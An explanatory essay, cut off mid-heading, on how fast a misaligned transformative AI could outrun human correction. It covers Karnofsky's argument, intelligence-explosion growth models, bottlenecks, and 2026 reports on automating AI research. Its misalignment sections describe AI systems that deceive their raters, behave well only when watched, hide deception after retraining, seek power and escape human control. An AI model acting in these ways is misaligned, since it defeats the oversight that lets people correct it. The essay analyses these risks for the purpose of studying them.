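# Misaligned Transformative AI in a Fast-Accelerating Economy: How Quickly Things Could Go Wrong

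## The claim and the terms it uses

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. One way it could do so is by taking over the work of scientists and engineers, including the work of building better AI systems. Technology could then advance much faster than it does now, and in time the economy could too. Systems trained by something like today's methods may be misaligned, meaning that they pursue objectives nobody intended. Several authors have argued that this fault would be especially dangerous in a world that changes within months, because people might not find and fix it before they lost the ability to do so.

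Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives a short version of this argument. It takes up a few lines in the summary of his 2021 series of blog posts on why this century could be the most important in human history.

### Karnofsky's argument

The summary, *The "most important century" blog post series*, starts with how economies grow. According to Karnofsky, for most of history more resources supported more people, who had more ideas, which produced more resources. In his example, eight ideas that each multiply the food supply by 1.5 turn 8 units of food into 205, which feed 205 people, who have 205 ideas. The loop stopped a couple of hundred years ago with the demographic transition. Population growth levelled off, so extra resources made people richer instead of more numerous, and new ideas kept coming at about the same pace.

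A technology that automated innovation would restore the missing step. More resources would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas, which would produce more resources. Karnofsky adds that under standard models of economic growth, taken literally, productivity would then go to infinity within this century. He concludes that if such a technology is ever developed, a radically unfamiliar future could follow very soon, and that if the AI systems are misaligned, "things could very quickly go sideways".

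In a later overview, *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, he suggests that AI could perhaps deliver the equivalent of hundreds of years of scientific and technological advancement in a few months, or faster. He uses the figure to make a different point, that a country with a few months' lead in AI could end up with technology hundreds of years ahead of everybody else's, but it indicates the scale he has in mind.

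The argument is conditional on the technology appearing and does not depend on when it appears. In *Are we trending toward transformative AI?*, Karnofsky estimated at the time that the chance of AI of roughly this kind was more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Someone who finds those odds much too high or much too low can still ask what would happen in the months after the technology appeared.

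### Five premises

The step from "AI automates innovation" to "things go sideways" is short on the page, but it needs five things to be true:

1. AI systems come to do essentially all the human work that advances science and technology, research on AI included.
2. Progress then accelerates, instead of running into limits that more research labour cannot shift.
3. The acceleration reaches the economy, so that what people produce and how they produce it change, and not only the state of the art in laboratories.
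4. The AI systems are misaligned.
5. People need more time to correct the fault than the change leaves them.

Each can be false while the others hold. AI systems might do all the research and still have to wait for a slow clinical trial. Laboratories might work far faster while hospitals and building firms carry on much as before. An acceleration driven by well-aligned systems could still go badly, but for reasons other than misalignment. Karnofsky's overview covers several such worries, including power struggles between countries and the legal status of digital minds.

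Not every version of the danger needs all five, either. An AI system that took control from inside the company that built it would not have to wait for the wider economy to change. The spread of AI through the economy would be central if people instead lost control gradually, as firms and governments handed over one decision after another.

In his summary, Karnofsky goes straight from fast change to trouble without estimating how long people would need to notice a fault, trace its cause and fix it. The correction time is the calendar time from when a fault arises to when a working fix is in place. "Very quickly" only has a meaning relative to the correction time. A world that changes over several months leaves plenty of room for a fix that takes a week, but none for a fix that takes two years.

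### Transformative AI and PASTA

Karnofsky, in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, describes transformative AI as "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future", but does not say how different the future has to be. His earlier definition from 2016, AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, is easier to work with. Forecasters often use something measurable, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth or the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive work, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked. All of these definitions concern effects, so nobody could establish that a system is transformative by examining the system alone.

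Karnofsky uses PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", to mean AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to advance science and technology. It could be one system, but he thinks it is more likely to be a collection of systems that develops piecemeal. Some might write papers, while others check them for errors, design manufacturing processes or allocate the work, each with its own customers and revenue. At some point, the collection would cover all the research work that used to require a person. He chose the term partly to avoid arguments about "artificial general intelligence". An AI could qualify as PASTA even if it were useless at many ordinary jobs.

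PASTA matters to the argument because people can copy software. Human researchers are scarce and their number grows slowly. When Karnofsky wrote, computers helped with innovation but had not removed that bottleneck. PASTA systems could copy themselves, run at different speeds, and work on cheaper ways of making more PASTA systems. Karnofsky thinks they might also rewrite themselves to become far more capable than any person, but his argument doesn't require this. Systems as good as people at making more PASTA systems would be enough to restore the loop.

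Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Then people build it into widely used products and workflows. Finally, it measurably affects productivity, labour markets or security. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because they are forecasting different stages. PASTA belongs to the first stage and transformative AI to the last.

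### Older versions of the idea, and takeoff

The worry is about as old as electronic computing. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) questioned the common belief that people cannot build a machine to think for them. The trade magazine Information Age quotes him as saying in a talk that year, "At some stage, therefore, we should have to expect the machines to take control."

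The idea of the feedback loop came from the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that a good enough machine could start designing a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. He thought the result could be utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so it was important to give them "the aim of serving human beings". By 1966 he had refined this into the version later authors cite. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people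 would need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Most of the later debate about misalignment concerns that condition.

The term "intelligence explosion" now means an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Good's definition starts from a machine that already surpasses every person at every intellectual task. Karnofsky's argument starts from less capable systems that can replace researchers, and it extends to all of science and technology.

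The terms for discussing speed come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He called the transition from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence the takeoff. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Bostrom was interested in how much people could do during the transition. A slow takeoff would give institutions time to try one response and then another, while a fast one would force people to rely on whatever they had prepared beforehand.

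Later writers have defined the start and end of takeoff differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Sarma and colleagues measure from human-level AI to substantially superhuman systems. A more practical starting point is when AI automates a key part of AI research, since the feedback begins then, and a natural end is when AI surpasses human experts in every field. Many people now also call a takeoff of about a year "fast", whereas Bostrom would have called it "moderate".

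### Misalignment

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues objectives that its developers did not intend and that people would not endorse. If a system faithfully carries out a criminal's instructions, the danger comes from misuse rather than misalignment. A system can pursue objectives without having cravings or grudges. Karnofsky's *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* compares such a system to a chess program, which "aims" for checkmate in the sense that it calculates the results of its possible moves and picks those that fit a plan for reaching it.

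Developers train modern AI systems largely by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a person or another program rates the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make well-rated behaviour more likely. The judge rates the behaviour it observes, and more than one rule can produce the same behaviour. In Karnofsky's example, a person asks an AI system questions and marks the answers good or bad. The intended rule is to answer honestly, accurately and helpfully. An unintended rule is to give whatever answer the judge will think correct. The two rules give the same answers except when the judge is mistaken, and then the unintended rule gets the better mark. Because the unintended rule never scores worse and sometimes scores better, a long enough training run favours it. The same can happen with a system that carries out plans, if some plans merely make the judge believe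 that the job went well.

Testing the finished system does not settle which rule it follows, because the tests also look at behaviour. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, another of Karnofsky's posts, illustrates this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that the company had programmed engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. The cars passed but emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide on the road. A sufficiently capable AI system could likewise behave well when it calculates that people are checking and can still modify it, and differently when they cannot. If developers catch a system deceiving them and retrain it until the incidents stop, it may have become honest or just better at not getting caught. Karnofsky guesses that regulators could measure the cars' emissions on the road and examine the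 device that produced the false readings. But nobody can safely run the equivalent road test by giving an AI system a real opportunity to disempower people, and the inside of a neural network is very hard to read. He mentions that research on methods for reading those internals might help, as might research on supervision strong enough to catch deception reliably.

He explicitly assumes that developers will keep using methods like today's, push for ever more ambitious and autonomous systems, and take no specific measures against the problem. He adopts the last assumption as a starting point, to see what would happen by default, and notes that estimates of the risk from misaligned AI range from about 1% to about 99%. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which sets out the case in order to criticise it, includes the same premise, that no one knows how to give a powerful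 AI system a specific goal and that there are theoretical reasons to expect training will generally produce a different one.

### Loss of control, and what it means to derail

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down AI systems that matter. A stray program on which nothing depends does not count. Karnofsky uses a stronger term in *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, where he writes of AI systems "defeating" humanity. He means that AIs rather than humans determine what happens in the world, whether they kill people or only contain them so that they cannot interfere. Loss of control can be much less severe. A government that could not switch off the systems running its power grid and its payments without bringing down both would have lost control of something that matters, even if it still decided everything else.

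Here, an economy derails when people stop deciding what its output is for, which can happen even during a boom. One of Karnofsky's examples of an unintended objective is a PASTA system whose work advancing technology or making money often gave it direct control over more electric power. It received good ratings whenever this happened, so it came to aim at electric power itself, and nobody noticed the difference until the system was already quite powerful. Such a system would build power stations, and the factories that supply them, as fast as it could. Measured output would rise, perhaps faster than ever before.

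## How automated AI research could speed itself up, and what could stop it

The loop in Karnofsky's argument runs through the whole economy, because somebody has to turn ideas into resources before the resources can pay for more AI systems. A shorter loop runs inside a single AI company, where AI systems help researchers improve the software behind the next AI systems, which then help more. Software here means training algorithms, code, data and the way the company organises its research, but not chips. A chip factory takes years to build, whereas a company can use an improved model in its own research almost at once. Most of the recent literature therefore deals with a software-driven intelligence explosion, which better software alone would cause, with a roughly constant stock of chips.

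In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue for taking seriously the possibility that automated AI research could speed itself up. The 22 authors include academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They describe a feedback loop in which better AI systems enlarge the research workforce by doing more of the tasks, faster and at lower cost, and the larger workforce then builds better AI systems. They concede that such feedback is ordinary, since engineers already use computers to design better computer chips. Automated AI research would differ in how much of the work the technology does. If AI systems did nearly all of AI research, each improvement would speed up nearly all of the work on the next one.

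### The size of the workforce

Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers a company could run if its AI systems reached expert level. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, models produced on average 5·10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing 10^13 by 5·10^5 gives 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ. They allow the tokens per researcher-day to be ten times lower or higher, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

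The calculation assumes that OpenAI uses all its capacity for research and none for customers. It also assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's. The figure of half a million tokens is based on what existing models produced in a day, not on how many tokens it would take to match an expert. Even if the central figure were a hundred times too high, the calculation would still give 200,000 researchers.

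It is less clear what automated researchers would achieve. Chan and colleagues consider the reverse case and suggest that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's human researchers were ten times fewer or slower. But Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the standard way of adding up research labour implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He reasonably finds this implausible. A workforce of 20 million would matter much more if its members were as good as the best human researchers than if they were merely competent.

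The workforce would also keep growing without new chips, because software improvements would let the same chips run more copies. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a language model at a given level of ability has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. Part of that drop comes from cheaper hardware, but they still expect the current pace of efficiency improvements to enlarge a fully automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

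### The condition for acceleration

A growing workforce does not guarantee accelerating progress, because ideas get harder to find. AI researchers cannot repeat gains they have already made, such as Tadepalli's examples of removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. In fields from agriculture to drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers.

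Economists have a simple equation for this, and Chan and colleagues apply it to AI software:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Software quality grows at the rate A^(−β) · E^λ, where A is the quality of the software and E is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra progress extra labour brings. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, the speedup is smaller because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. As software improves, A^(−β) falls, so labour has to grow to keep the growth rate steady.

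As long as people do the research, effective labour (E) grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation, it grows with the software (A). If all the improvements let AI systems run on less computing power, doubling A doubles the number of copies the same chips can run, so E is proportional to A. The improvements might instead reduce the computing power needed to train a system of a given ability, and the company might use the computing power it saves to train a more capable one. In that case, E is also proportional to A if effective labour rises in step with capability, an assumption that Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable.

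Substituting E = kA into the equation gives a growth rate of c · A^(λ−β), where c is a constant. This rate rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β. The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio λ/β, so growth accelerates when r is greater than 1. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant. If r is less than 1, the growth rate falls as the software improves, even though AI systems do all the work.

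Each doubling of software quality doubles the automated workforce, but it also makes further ideas harder to find, so keeping up the old growth rate takes 2^(1/r) times as much labour. With r = 1.39, that is 1.65 times as much, so the doubled workforce is more than enough and growth speeds up. With r = 0.8, it is 2.4 times as much, so the doubled workforce is too small and growth slows.

The equation leaves out compute for experiments, data, and tasks that only people can do. It also can't hold forever because, as Chan and colleagues note, r must eventually drop below 1 as AI progress runs into computational and physical limits. Nobody knows how far away those limits are.

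### Seventeen months to a tenfold speed-up

Chan and colleagues take the two exponents from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), in which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated them from the history of three subfields of AI research. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39. With these values, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long as the last.

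They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone currently take to double training efficiency. Progress becomes ten times faster after software quality doubles log₂(10)/0.39 ≈ 8.5 times, which they round up to nine.

| Doubling | Length in months | Months since full automation | Software quality at the end (start = 1) | Pace of progress at the end (start = 1) |
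|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 7.9 | 4 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 10.5 | 8 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 16 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 14.0 | 32 | 3.9 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 15.1 | 64 | 5.1 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 16.0 | 128 | 6.6 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 16.7 | 256 | 8.7 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 17.2 | 512 | 11.4 |

After about 17 months, AI progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at the starting pace would take about five weeks.

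Progress speeds up most towards the end of those months, which matters for anyone trying to correct a fault. A year after full automation, progress is only about three times as fast as at the start, which might feel hectic but manageable. The last five doublings then take less than five months together. A team that found a problem at the end of the first year and needed six months to fix it would finish after the ninth doubling.

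The table starts from a first doubling of 4.5 months, which is at the quick end of the estimates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which means training efficiency doubled about every nine months. Starting from nine months doubles every length of time in the table, so the tenfold speed-up takes nearly three years.

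Progress could also be faster than estimated. Chan and colleagues assume that a fully automated research programme would start at the pace of today's mostly human one. If millions of expert-level AI researchers started work at once, the first doubling might take much less time.

### How well anyone knows r

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. But two of their three 90% intervals reach well below 1, so on this evidence alone, progress after full automation could also slow down.

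Other estimates vary at least as widely. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson argued from the historical record that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, with values of r between 1 and 4. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated r at 1.2, with a range extending far below and far above 1. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) found a central value below 1 for computer chess. Tadepalli collects these figures and adds his own.

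| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several domains | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | a third subfield | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
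| Tadepalli | language models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but how far above matters a lot. If β and the first doubling are the same as in the 17-month example, Davidson and Houlden's value of 1.2 gives a tenfold speed-up after about 31 months, while Tadepalli's 1.07 takes about seven years. Research accelerates in both cases, but the slower acceleration would leave people far more time to find and correct faults.

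Tadepalli's figure is lower partly because it is based on how efficiently a company can run its models, while the older estimates of r for AI research are based on how efficiently it can train them. The size of an automated workforce depends on running efficiency. His main source tracks the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, and implies that efficiency grows about 3.2-fold a year. Because that estimate rests on a few open models over a short period, he pools it with three training-based estimates, which lowers it to about 2.5-fold. Research staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of efficiency growth by the logarithm of staff growth gives 1.07, compared with about 1.36 without the pooling.

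Chan and colleagues list further reasons to doubt the estimates of r. Companies were rapidly increasing their compute throughout the period the estimates cover, and some advances help mainly at scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in small runs. Some of the progress credited to research may therefore have come from more chips, in which case r would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing. The estimates could also be too low, because most ignore improvements companies make to a model after its initial training. Nobody has a good measure of research labour. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each field, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields.

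### The time between rounds of research

In the 17-month example, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings would take only about 19 months in total. Taken literally, this means software quality would be infinite by then. Nobody expects this to happen, but many models of an intelligence explosion also reach infinity in a finite time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces this to the assumption that improvement is continuous.

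In practice, AI research happens in rounds. A company finds some improvements, trains a new system, and uses that system to find the next improvements. Ord calls the length of a round the "generation time". If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period. Each round improves software quality by a finite amount, so quality stays finite throughout that period, however large the improvements become.

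He proves that growth goes to infinity at a definite date only if two conditions hold. The rounds must shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time, and their gains must add up to infinity. The second condition is easy to meet. If the first round takes half a year, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into one year, and each needs to add only the same fixed amount. If the first condition fails, even very large gains cannot make up for it. For example, if the nth round takes 1/n years, the total time grows without limit, so there is no such date even if each round multiplies capability by an astronomically large number.

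Ord concludes that we should by default expect growth that is faster than any exponential but doesn't reach infinity in finite time. He thinks generation times will probably hit a floor, because some steps in building a better system take a minimum amount of time. Automation might first shorten the generation time, which would keep raising the growth rate. Once the generation time stopped falling, growth would settle into a very fast exponential, then level off as the systems approached a ceiling, perhaps set by the available data or the type of hardware.

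Long training runs are the most obvious candidate for a floor on the time software quality takes to double. Chan and colleagues note that these runs can currently take three months or more. In their example, every doubling from the third onwards takes less than three months. By the ninth, software quality would have to double about six times during a single three-month run.

Companies can partly avoid the delay from training new systems from scratch. They can keep improving the same model after its initial training, which takes less time than starting again. They can also use better training methods to reach a given level of ability in a shorter run, but then they cannot use the same gain to make their systems more capable. Eth and Davidson concluded that such workarounds could allow a runaway loop despite the delay. Chan and colleagues are less sure how much the workarounds help, and say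 that direct evidence is lacking.

None of this makes fast progress safe. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year without being an explosion in the mathematical sense. His analysis suggests that the final, vertical part of the curve is less likely, but the time to correct a misaligned system may run out long before that point.

Growth that will become infinite in a finite time is hard to recognise at its onset. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after looks like the start of it, but that pattern can continue indefinitely without ever reaching infinity. The outcome depends on the whole course of the curve, so a few months of measurements can neither confirm it nor rule it out. Ord suggests that AI companies might have to report their generation times, which would at least show whether each round of improvement was shorter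 than the last.

### Chips for experiments

AI researchers spend much of their time testing ideas, and these tests require chips. In a software-driven explosion, the number of automated researchers multiplies but the number of chips does not, so each researcher would soon have almost no chips for experiments. Whether that stops progress depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. A company with many more researchers might design better experiments and run fewer of them, or it might end up with many good ideas that it lacks the chips to test.

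Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used companies' past behaviour to study whether compute and labour can replace each other in AI research. Compute has become much cheaper relative to salaries. If companies respond to such a change by using far more compute per employee, one can probably replace the other, but if they keep the ratio roughly fixed, research needs both. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of compute to labour rises when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute.

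If the elasticity is above 1, AI labour can replace experiments well enough that whether an explosion happens depends on the usual condition, r > 1. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion could then happen only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because it would mean that even a fixed staff of human researchers could produce an explosion.

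They gathered 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and fitted two models. In the first, research depends on the amount of compute, and the elasticity is 2.58. In the second, research depends on the number of experiments run at close to the size of the company's largest models, which become more expensive as the models grow. The elasticity is then −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments. The same data therefore support an intelligence explosion under the first model and rule it out under the second.

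The data provide only weak support for either result. No company in the sample supplied a figure for its research compute every year, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second model, this means assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The first result also depends on how they calculate the price of compute. A different method lowers the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold between a possible explosion and an implausible one, though only by about one standard error.

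The usual reply is that researchers can learn from small experiments, as they already do when they predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones. AI systems might get better at this, but they would have to keep improving at it throughout the explosion to remove the limit set by compute. If researchers could learn what they need from experiments a thousand times smaller than the largest models, they could run a thousand times as many, but the stock of chips would still limit the number. More efficient algorithms wouldn't remove the limit either, because they reduce the compute needed for the experiments and the large models in the same proportion.

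Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed and ask for more data. That seems right, so the need for experiments remains perhaps the most serious obstacle, since a high r would not overcome it.

### Tasks that AI systems cannot do

The equation for r assumes full automation. A company that has automated nine-tenths of its research still needs people for the last tenth, and they may hold up everything else. This follows a familiar pattern in economics, where the activities that don't improve limit overall output when others become enormously productive.

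The limit depends on how well more work on some tasks can make up for less on others. Tadepalli derives a formula for the most a company could achieve with unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks. If no task can make up for another, automating 90% of the work allows at most ten times the original research output, with all the people moved to the remaining 10%. His baseline assumes that tasks can partly substitute for each other, with an elasticity of 0.61, taken from an economic model by the research organisation Epoch AI. This raises the limit to about 370 times the original output.

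Any fixed share of human work therefore sets a limit, but the limit rises as the share shrinks. Tadepalli shows that an explosion doesn't need full automation, provided that AI systems improve fast enough in two ways. They must become more efficient at the tasks they can already do, so that the same chips supply more labour, and they must become able to do more of the tasks. If they only become more efficient, people become the bottleneck, and if they only take on more tasks, a fixed amount of AI labour gets spread too thinly.

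He estimates a number for each, on the same scale as r, and both have to exceed 1. The number for efficiency is the 1.07 in the table above, and the number for capability is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both numbers exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. He stresses that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges that he chose to cover the published evidence. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws.

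According to this calculation, hard-to-automate tasks are a smaller obstacle than one might expect. The result depends heavily on how Tadepalli measures capability. Nobody has a list of all AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do, so he uses the time horizon published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. He assumes that tasks differ in difficulty only by their length and that a system can do all tasks up to its horizon and none beyond it. He estimates from the lengths of 96 METR tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people.

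Research tasks can be hard for reasons other than length. A good researcher may need only a minute to see that a project is not worth doing. AI might help with some parts of research and not others, and Cunningham and colleagues mention a lack of "taste" as one reason. The METR tasks also go up to about 16 hours, as Ord points out, whereas research projects can take months. Tadepalli has to extrapolate from short tasks to long ones without data on whether the pattern holds. He also leaves out the compute that experiments need, so a company could pass both of his tests and still run short of chips.

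Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek also find that sufficiently fast automation could overcome such bottlenecks, using a model that includes both hardware and software. But Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks will slow the rest.

### Data and the limits of working in parallel

AI companies trained their earlier models mostly on text from the internet. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of such data will grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are.

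In mathematics and programming, companies train models on their own attempts at problems, using a program to check which attempts succeed. This method suits AI research fairly well, because a system can change some training code and measure whether the change helped. It is less suited to biology, where results come from laboratory experiments that are often slow and very noisy.

A shortage of data might not stop the loop, but it could make AI progress uneven. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as finding more efficient algorithms, from the broad ones that most valuable work requires. AI systems might improve explosively at narrow tasks while their broad capabilities lag behind. In a related point about efficiency, Ord argues that even unlimited compute might not produce a system that excels at tasks where no program can check the answers. A misaligned system with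 these uneven abilities would be very capable at writing software, and perhaps at breaking into it, but less capable at running a company or a laboratory.

The remaining obstacle is that research cannot be divided up without limit. Twenty million researchers cannot start the second experiment in a series until the first has finished. Chan and colleagues, citing Philip Trammell's *The bounded parallelizability of R&D* (July 2026), acknowledge that the usual equation may not apply to so much labour. Economists have tested it against growth of a few percent a year, while an intelligence explosion could involve rates of 10% or more. Even infinite labour could not bring infinite progress, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can only work so fast.

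The exponent λ is meant to capture part of this, since it falls when researchers duplicate each other's work. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, so the average of 1.40 in the 17-month example is odd. It would mean that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. If λ is reduced to 1 and β is lowered to keep r the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. The delay is modest, but it shows that r alone does not determine the speed. Reducing λ also doesn't solve Trammell's problem, because the equation keeps λ constant as the workforce grows, while in practice the twenty-millionth researcher would probably add much less than the thousandth.

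### How strong the loop is now

All of this concerns a future in which AI does most or all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to make progress self-sustaining, while people still do much of the work. They call progress self-sustaining if it would accelerate even without more staff or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues add up two effects of better algorithms on further progress. The direct effect usually slows progress, because the easiest improvements have already been found. The indirect effect is that better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find improvements faster. They calculate the strength of this indirect effect by multiplying the strengths of its two links, so it is weak if either link is weak. Progress accelerates if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of further improvement by more than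 1% through both effects combined.

They then make a rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability into one score. They calculate that for the loop to sustain itself, each one-point increase would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The actual gain has been about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents (AI tools that write and run programs largely on their own), so on these figures the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

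The 9% is based on AI engineers' reports of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They think the gain per point has been rising lately, so they do not rule out that it will soon pass the threshold. To narrow the range, they would need figures that only the companies have: how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide their research budget between people, data and different uses of chips, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI.

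## How far AI research has been automated so far

During 2026 the AI companies published some of the figures needed to determine how strong the feedback loop is, and Anthropic let METR examine many more. METR staff spent eleven weeks working inside the company. After they published their findings in November, several forecasters predicted that AI would take over AI research in 2027.

The published figures measure different things. AI can write most of a company's code without doubling what its researchers achieve, because researchers also choose experiments and interpret results. Even if researchers did achieve twice as much, models might not improve twice as fast, because experiments also need chips.

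### How much of the work AI does

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so Claude was in effect rating its own contribution. The ratings may be too high, but the same bias in both months would not have produced such a large rise.

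Claude's 26% share of the work does not speed research up much by itself. If that share refers to working time, Claude's part takes no time, and people do the other 74% at their old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Any further gain has to come from AI helping with the work that people still lead.

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built what it calls an "automated research intern". In *Research acceleration*, the company defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

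On 17 November OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for two new models. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its conclusion that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released outside the company that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The other model, Sol, does not meet it. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities, "High" meant that the model helped as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The next level, "Critical", required either fully automated AI research or producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If OpenAI still used those definitions, the November classification is roughly consistent with the company already having an automated research intern in September.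 The conclusion covers only released models, so unreleased ones may have met the threshold earlier.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues independently tested agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. They gave the agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. Two papers are a tiny sample, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since. Still, counting lines of code would miss the gap found here between doing the engineering and producing research that experts on the question would accept.

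### How long a task AI can finish

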